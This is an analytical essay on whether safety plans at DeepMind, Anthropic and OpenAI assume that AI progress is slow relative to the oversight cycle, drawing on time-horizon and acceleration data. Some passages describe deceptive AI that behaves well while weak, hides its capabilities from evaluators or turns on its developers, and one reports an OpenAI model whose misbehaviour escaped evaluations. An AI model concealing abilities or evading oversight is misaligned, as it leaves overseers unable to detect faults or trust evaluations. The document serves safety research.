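# Smooth AI progress and the time oversight needs: how to judge the continuity premise in safety plans

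## What continuous progress means and why safety plans need it

Companies that develop advanced AI learn about safety largely by building a model, testing it, correcting the faults they find and applying the lessons to the next one. Many of their safety plans therefore depend on the continuity premise, the assumption that capabilities grow gradually enough for developers to learn from each system before a much stronger one exists. The usual defence of this premise is that jumps are rare in AI. A jump is a one-step rise in capability far larger than the previous trend predicts.

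A curve without jumps can still be very steep. A measure of capability that doubles every seven months and one that doubles every week both grow exponentially, and both are straight, unbroken lines on a logarithmic chart. If testing and correcting a model takes three months, the seven-month measure rises by about a third in that time, and most of what the testers learned probably still holds for the newer model. The weekly measure doubles thirteen times, so the newest model scores about 8,000 times higher than the one being tested.

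### Three things that "continuous" can mean

The word "continuous" runs together three properties that a plan needs to keep apart.

- **Input continuity** means that capability has no jumps relative to computation, data and research effort. A little more of these inputs buys a little more capability. How quickly the inputs themselves arrive is left open.
- **A slow calendar pace** means that capability rises only modestly per month or per year. Most people probably hear this in the word "gradual".
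- **A slow pace relative to the oversight cycle** means that capability rises only modestly while people do one full round of safety work. The oversight cycle runs from a system's first use, including use inside the company, until people have evaluated it, understood and corrected its faults, and checked the correction.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes input continuity but explicitly makes no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time.

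Image generation in the 2010s had input continuity and a fast calendar pace. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Yet Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) points out that no project leapt far ahead of the rest. Each paper made minor improvements on the one before and used more computation.

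Input continuity doesn't guarantee that oversight can keep up, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a capability doubles once a year, exactly in step with the computation that goes into it, which is slow by the standards of recent AI. Suppose also that the worst faults appear only after long use, so a full oversight cycle takes three years. By the time developers have a correction they trust, the current model is eight times as capable as the one they corrected. If capability instead doubled every month but a cycle took three days, it would grow by only about 7% per cycle. For learning from one system to the next, then, the calendar pace of progress matters only relative to the length of the oversight cycle.

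### The loop, and where time enters it

These plans count on developers learning in a loop, in which they build a system, evaluate it, find its faults, correct them, check the correction and build the next system. Much ordinary AI engineering works the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

The loop is attractive because developers can make mistakes and recover from them. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of a long dispute about the speed of AI progress, explains that if powerful AI arrives gradually, people can test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments in. If it arrives suddenly, people must have the theory of how to make it safe ready beforehand, with no trial and error.

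Barnett applies the same reasoning to deception. An AI system might behave well while it is weak and turn on its developers once they can no longer modify it. Developers could respond with extreme caution, so that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could catch and shut down misbehaving systems as they appear. Barnett argues that the second approach is workable when each system is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the AI systems that monitor it, so that a failure looks more like a bad product launch than a seizure of power.

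Each of these steps takes time, for different reasons. Evaluators need tasks hard enough to challenge the model, and these are running short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The company's own tests miss some capabilities, which are discovered only after a period of real use in which many users try many things. Developers then have to understand a fault before they can correct it with any confidence. Checking the correction is difficult because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can pass the same test as one that has stopped misbehaving. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives this measurement problem as a reason why safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research.

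A company can train its next model without waiting for any of this. While its evaluators are still working on the current model, it can use that model, faults included, to help build the successor. Anthropic observes that if people cannot review code as fast as AI writes it, their review becomes the bottleneck in AI development. The company can then slow down to the speed of its reviewers, or it can review less, which keeps development moving but removes the part of the process that made it safe. Chan and colleagues call the result the oversight gap, meaning the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They add that a company may have the staff and tools for oversight and still forgo it because of the cost.

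Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to take off suddenly, objects that even perfectly smooth progress could have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a minor journal paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. In hindsight, with the right measure, people would see the same steady growth throughout. A deceptive system would make this worse, because it could hide its abilities until it no longer needed to, and evaluators would see no progress until a sudden jump.

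The objection challenges the evaluation step without refuting input continuity. Developers learn from what they can observe, so smooth progress they cannot see gives them no warning. Yudkowsky also grants that an AI able to conceal most of what it does will come before one able to conceal everything, but he thinks it might come only two hours before. Continuity therefore provides a weaker precursor but doesn't guarantee time to study it.

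### Slow, fast, smooth and sharp

Much of the confusion comes from the terms used for "takeoff", AI's shift from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

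In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave "slow takeoff" a different meaning. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The definition specifies the order of these doublings but doesn't limit how fast growth can be. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If output doubled over four years and again in the fifth, it would have quadrupled in five years, and the takeoff would still count as slow. Under Bostrom's scheme, it would probably count as moderate.

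World output is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily but contributes little to the economy until it is close to transformative. Output would then rise sharply, and Christiano's test could record a fast takeoff despite the gradual technical progress. Regulation could have a similar effect by keeping useful but imperfect systems off the market. So a takeoff that the test classifies as slow may still be too quick for any institution to follow, and developers may have had years to study a technology whose takeoff it classifies as fast.

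Barnett preferred the word "continuous", arguing that clock time matters less than whether a single project breaks with past trends and gains capabilities far beyond everyone else's. That is a reasonable priority when the question is who ends up with power, but the learning loop also needs time to deal with problems as they come up, and the absence of a runaway project does not guarantee that time. Barnett's argument can still hold if monitoring systems improve as fast as the systems they monitor, but that is an assumption about oversight that the shape of the capability curve does not establish.

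In a 2024 LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raymond Arnold warned that policymakers who hear "slow" will predictably think they have more time. Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time. In a smooth takeoff, AI of middling ability already helps to build better AI, whereas in a sharp one nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Scott Alexander had made a similar point in 2023 using the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though it is continuous and no spot is much higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away.

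### How automated AI R&D steepens a smooth curve

Arnold's mechanism is called automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues divide this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take on any share of it, from suggesting hypotheses to staffing whole research teams. At present, that share varies by task. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude also matched or outperformed skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

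This need not produce a jump. If each doubling of capability takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, for example, 500 researchers need two years for a doubling. If AI systems add the equivalent of another 500 researchers, a doubling takes one year, and if they bring the total to 12,000, it takes a month. The curve of capability against research effort stays the same, because every doubling still takes 1,000 researcher-years, but the curve of capability against time becomes 24 times steeper. Input continuity holds throughout because research effort is one of the inputs, and it is the one that has grown.

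Real research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so the feedback could also fade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses a standard model from growth economics to tell the cases apart. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, hold the stock of computing hardware fixed and let AI do all the research. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are equal, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If $\beta$ is larger, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if $\lambda$ is larger, each takes less time. With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 1.5, a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3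 months, and the curve has no breaks. In the idealised equation, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, though physical limits would end the process well before then.

It is not settled which case applies to AI. Progress accelerates if the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites estimates that put this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other areas of software, the middle estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computation that experiments use, which makes its growth estimates too high. It leaves out the growth of computing hardware as well, which makes them too low.

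Yudkowsky has long argued that self-improvement will produce an explosion. In Alexander's account, Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. This is a good argument against a jump, but it also implies that the acceleration starts early, while the systems are still weak enough to study.

The acceleration appears to have started. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates a drastic speed-up to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He warns that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October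 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, also found faster progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that automated AI R&D probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

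## Identifying which kind of continuity a plan assumes

A safety plan can rest on the continuity premise without spelling it out. A company may write that progress is "gradual" or "steady" and go straight on to the tests it intends to run. Four questions bring out the rest:

1. What does the plan expect not to jump? It may be general capability, a single dangerous skill such as hacking, or the usefulness of released products.
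2. Relative to what? The yardstick may be computation and research effort, the calendar, the company's own past trend, or the amount of oversight available.
3. Over what interval? A plan may need smoothness from one model to the next, across a tenfold increase in computation, or over a year.
4. Which safety step depends on it, and what does that step use up? Some tests mostly use computation, while others need weeks of expert attention or months of ordinary use.

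A plan has to measure the smoothness of progress in the same units as its safety work. If it expects small steps per unit of computation but its safety work takes months, it also needs a premise about how much computation is added in a month. That premise used to be easy to overlook because computation grew regularly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. While growth is that regular, a given step in computation corresponds to a roughly predictable length of time.

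### Google DeepMind: smooth relative to inputs

In the same paper, published in April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers answer most of the four questions explicitly. They expect no large jumps in general AI capabilities relative to computation, data and R&D effort. They don't commit to a pace in calendar time because they think AI that automates research could plausibly set off runaway acceleration. They describe the interval as the "next several scales" of AI development and give no figure in months.

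Two parts of their approach depend on approximate continuity. They expect to test their methods repeatedly as capabilities improve, and so catch mistaken assumptions that weaker systems would not have exposed. They also plan only for capabilities they can foresee. For example, a company can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking, and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate models before any model can smuggle out a copy of itself. Without approximate continuity, they would have to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems at any moment. If AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

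Safety plans that assume continuity can accept sudden improvements that are not too large, frequent or general. An improvement is too large if a model goes from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in one jump. Reliability matters because the severe harms involve complex plans, which an erratic model would struggle to carry out. Improvements are too frequent if the AI company cannot deal with them with reasonable effort, since nobody can keep up an emergency response indefinitely. An improvement is too general if it occurs across the board. If a model improves suddenly in only one narrow skill, its weaknesses elsewhere will probably still stop it from completing real tasks.

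In a footnote, the researchers count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump because it would have much the same implications. They count it only when capabilities accelerate relative to computation, data and R&D effort, not relative to time. This fits their definition better than their reason for the rule. If drastic acceleration matters because it catches developers unprepared, a large, rapid increase in research effort could do that too, unless their preparations also speed up.

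Whether progress looks continuous also depends on which input a plan measures it against. The researchers note that changes made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities for little extra computation. Someone outside the company might discover such a technique and apply it to a model already on sale, giving users everywhere capabilities that nobody had tested. This might be ordinary progress relative to research effort, but a company that tracked only training computation would see a jump.

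### The gap between smooth inputs and time to test

In their summary, the DeepMind researchers assume that capabilities will not jump if inputs increase relatively gradually. But inputs could stop rising gradually once research is automated.

A simple model separates the two issues. Let $E$ be effective compute, which multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency gains that come from research. Suppose capability $C$ follows it smoothly, as $C = E^{\varepsilon}$. Over an oversight cycle of length $T$, capability then grows by

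$$\frac{C(t+T)}{C(t)} = \left(\frac{E(t+T)}{E(t)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Input continuity is the claim that the exponent $\varepsilon$ is modest and doesn't jump as $E$ grows. The time available for testing also depends on the fraction in brackets, which input continuity doesn't constrain.

The difference can be large. Alongside the fourfold annual growth in computation, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. Together these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in a three-month cycle. With an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, capability rises by about 35% per cycle. If automated researchers made efficiency double ten times as fast, roughly every 24 days, while computation grew as before, effective compute would rise 19-fold in the same three months and capability would more than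 quadruple. The continuity assumption would still hold because the exponent hasn't changed, but by the time testers finished evaluating a model, it would be far behind the current one.

The limits on acceptable surprises have the same problem. If one serious surprise comes with every tenfold rise in effective compute, there would be about one a year at the slower pace and about five at the faster pace. A team that can handle one emergency effort a year may not manage five, even though the relation between inputs and capabilities is the same at both paces.

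Infrequent testing also makes smooth progress look like a series of large jumps. The DeepMind researchers found only a few cases in which a model's score on a task rose from around chance to above 90%. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models. In both cases, training computation had increased roughly tenfold or more. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, since new models rarely use that much more computation than existing ones. But the reassurance depends on testers examining the models in between. If development outpaces testing and they study only one model per tenfold increase, they may not see a capability until it is fully developed, even though closer testing would have revealed it earlier.

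Rapid growth in capability hampers testing more than forecasting. If capability follows inputs, developers who know how much research effort they are about to apply can roughly predict the resulting capability and build some safeguards beforehand. But they can't use a forecast to find faults that nobody has thought of, which repeated testing was meant to catch.

The researchers recognise much of this. They write that AI with expert-level ability in machine-learning research may well cause a large jump relative to time without breaking their assumption. They propose that AI also do much of the safety work. A rise that is sudden in calendar time would then look closer to trend when plotted against the labour that went into analysing and preparing for it. The full argument therefore also assumes that oversight effort grows roughly in step with research effort, which needs its own evidence.

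Even under that premise, the plan depends partly on calendar time, because the researchers also count on users to find capabilities that the company missed, and users need time to do that no matter how much labour the company can apply.

### Anthropic: a threshold on speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) addresses pace directly. It defines a threshold for automated R&D, which the company crosses if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

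The test for dramatic acceleration has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that would probably bring even greater acceleration if the trend continued. A doubling due to more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity would not count.

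Doubling here means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year at baseline, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold increase in one year, because two years of ninefold growth multiply together (9 × 9).

This threshold covers a case that DeepMind's definition misses, in which progress stays smooth but speeds up because AI is doing the research. The words "or expect" also let Anthropic act on a forecast before the data are complete. Anthropic's earlier policy, in force from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough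 ones. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute rises fourfold in about seven and a half months. At the doubled rate, this takes just under four months, close to the three-month interval that Anthropic had found too short.

Anthropic's present policy requires it to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. In the policy's example figures, effective compute grows threefold over six months at the baseline rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. Anthropic must also publish analyses of individual models when risks rise significantly, which partly makes up for the extra growth between reports at the doubled rate.

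A rate threshold also has gaps, mainly because it compares progress with past progress and ignores the length of the oversight cycle. It would give no warning if evaluators were already falling behind at the old rate. Doubled progress, on the other hand, might be manageable if evaluators had become four times as fast. The requirement about causes leaves another gap, since evaluators have just as little time when the acceleration comes from a huge purchase of chips. Because the measure is aggregate, a sharp rise in one dangerous skill could barely change it, although Anthropic has separate thresholds for some dangers, such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

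In July, Anthropic also considered a case that had caused internal discussion, in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes, so the overall rate is constant or falling. The company would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable if the concern is runaway growth, since growth per cycle would be no higher than before. But AI would be doing a much larger share of the research, and people would have more machine-made work to check.

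The volume of that work can grow a great deal before overall progress doubles. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training computation as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate by themselves. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain. Even the low end would mean that AI had transformed the work well before overall progress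 doubled.

The speed-up is also hard to measure in practice. METR's plausible range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, includes values above and below the line that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls an early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both judgements can be true because faster progress can shorten the time for dealing with the next model without making the current one dangerous.

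Crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, systematic alignment assessments and outside review, but it does not necessarily provide more time. Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations: when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. In a close race with less careful rivals, Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold and continue at the same speed.

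### OpenAI: learning from deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in one discontinuous moment. If AGI arrived that way, developers could only practise for the moment by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. It therefore releases models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment, so that real use reveals risks and society has time to adapt.

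OpenAI counts it as an advantage for safety that the usefulness of AI systems has grown "steadily over the years". This assumes gradual growth in usefulness from one system to the next, measured in calendar time. Safety work relies on feedback from real use, which also takes calendar time to collect and interpret, so the argument depends on the historical pace continuing. If the interval between systems shrank from a year to a month, progress might still feel steady to OpenAI's customers, but the company would have a twelfth of the time to learn from each system. OpenAI does look for safety methods that improve as models become more capable, but acknowledges that nobody has yet proved this will work for superintelligence. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

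An older version of the case relied more explicitly on having time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post in which two outsiders reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that a slow takeoff would give people more time to work out empirically how to solve the safety problem. It also quotes a suggestion by OpenAI's leaders that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. One reader objected that a company cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely determines the speed. Unlike a policy of releasing models step by step, an agreed limit would be one answer to that objection.

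By 2026 OpenAI was relying less on steady progress and more on its own ability to stop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that worked autonomously for long periods and misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. Only a limited group inside the company had access to the model, and their use was monitored. OpenAI paused that access, turned the failures into new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing before deployment must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

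This argument is stronger than the appeal to steady growth because it allows for some surprises. But it holds only if faults appear during limited use, before they do serious damage, and monitors notice them. The company also has to wait for the repair before it expands access or uses the model to build a successor.

OpenAI has since extended the idea from deployment to training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development. The company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any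 frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If developers follow such a rule, progress depends on having the evidence, and the plan no longer has to assume that progress would be slow in calendar time without the rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds on the level of a capability. At the "High" level, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment, and at the "Critical" level they must do so during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. A level threshold applies to a dangerous skill however quickly it arrived, whereas Anthropic's measure of aggregate speed might miss it. But level thresholds work only if developers test often enough to notice when a model crosses one. When growth per cycle is high, a model could pass from below "High" to "Critical" between two rounds of tests.

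OpenAI's policy proposals come closest to stating the continuity premise in terms of oversight. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies and governments to act together so that safety "keeps pace with capabilities". OpenAI also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Both proposals assume that people must act to keep safety matched to capability, whereas the original case for iterative deployment relied largely on the historical record for that match.

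The table lists the main assumption in each company's approach and the further premise that must be true before developers can count on having time to learn.

| Plan | What should stay gradual | Relative to | Interval | Safety step that depends on it | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | General capabilities | Computation, data and R&D effort | The next several scales | Repeated testing and preparation for foreseeable capabilities | Oversight effort grows with research effort |
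| Anthropic | The rate of aggregate progress | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | One year, against a baseline of at least three model generations | Added security, logging, alignment assessment and outside review once the rate doubles | Oversight can cope with anything below the doubled rate |
| OpenAI | Usefulness | The calendar | One system to the next | Learning from deployment | Faults appear in limited use, and development waits for repairs |

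## Checking the capability record for jumps and acceleration

The same AI progress can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another, so anyone checking the record must first choose a measure. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{50}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the 50-step task | Steps the model can complete half the time |
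|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |

All three columns describe the same models. Accuracy per step rises by only a tenth from top to bottom, while the chance of finishing the task rises more than a hundredfold. The last column, $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, doubles and then grows fivefold.

Harm tends to depend on the success rate for the whole sequence (middle column), because someone breaking into a computer network needs every step to work. Developers can get warning of it from the success rate per step (first column). If they tested only for completed break-ins, they would see success rates of 0.5% and then 8%, and might think the skill was years away, when four more percentage points per step would raise the rate of completed break-ins to 61%.

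In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues catalogued what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until training computation passed some level, and then scored far better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most such cases came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They could also make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric. The underlying improvement was therefore gradual in the cases they re-examined. But a developer benefits from this only by knowing beforehand which partial credit to track, and nobody knows that for many real tasks.

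### Can a capability curve have a meaningful slope?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to nearly all such charts. Lewis argues that telling whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. AI has no such scale. Benchmarks put models in roughly the right order, but a ten-point gain at the bottom of a test could be a smaller improvement than a two-point gain at the top. A change in the curve's slope might then reflect only how the test's designers happened to space the difficulty of their questions.

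The objection is right about gradual curves but weaker against sharp bends. Replacing a score $y$ with a smooth, increasing function of it, $f(y)$, multiplies the slope at each moment by $f'(y)$. Because $y$ is practically the same just before and just after a bend, both slopes change by the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same. A suitable $f$ can, however, straighten a gradual upward curve. In practice there are too few models to measure a slope at a single moment, so analysts compare averages over a year or more on either side of a bend, and the choice of scale matters again. It helps to use units that people can interpret and to check whether measures built in different ways speed up at about the same time.

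The way people collect the data can distort the record in two more ways. When models can solve nearly every task in a test, scores flatten even if the models keep improving, and the few remaining tasks decide the result. When people then add harder tasks, progress may appear to speed up because the test has changed. The timing of releases can also mislead, since a burst of launches can look like acceleration and a long gap between launches can look like a jump.

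### Time horizons

METR's time horizon resembles the last column of the table above, with human working time in place of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff estimate one. They pay skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they lack reliable times, they use expert estimates. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

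$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on test tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours or can do anything a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people whose times were used came to them without background, as a new contractor would. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, always failed on another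 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The shape of the fitted curve can also mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes the low estimate to the model's failure on every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons grow a little over threefold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second.

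Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period and the tasks, so the difference between the first figure and the second doesn't establish that the doubling time shrank steadily. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it fitted trends to both the old and new results.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
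| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised trend uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. In both columns, progress is faster in more recent periods. The change of tasks alone makes the recent doubling times about a fifth shorter in the revised trend. The revision made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

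The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the bottom row. So the time-horizon record supports a marked acceleration around 2024, but doesn't clearly show that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026.

The same data allow a rough check for jumps. One way to measure a step is to take the number of days it would have required on the existing trend and subtract the days that actually passed. With a doubling time of 131 days, the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to the 121 minutes of OpenAI's o3 should have taken about 133 days. It took 51, so o3 arrived nearly three months early. GPT-5, at 214 minutes, came almost exactly on time relative to o3, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, came about a month late relative to GPT-5. None of these steps is a jump, and o3's lead is well within the error of the estimates, since METR's interval for that model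 runs from 74 to 201 minutes.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

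Measurements on long tasks are less reliable for other reasons too. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. METR's analysis of modelling assumptions (2026) also found that results became more sensitive to analysts' choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

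Lewis's objection applies here as well, because an hour of human work is not a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was almost flat across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises.

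This probably explains some of the acceleration. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed the flat stretch in between. Steady improvement over those two years would have produced unusually quick doublings. But the flat stretch can't explain doublings every three or four months at horizons of many hours, where Fithian finds the relation close to a straight line.

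### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A line can always be bent to fit past data, so a better test is whether a bent line predicts later data more accurately than a straight one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, applied this test to four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

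One of the measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others were METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch's mathematics index shows how benchmarks of different difficulty can share a scale. It gives each model an ability $\theta_i$ and each question a difficulty $b_j$ and a sensitivity $a_j$, and chooses the values that best fit

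$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

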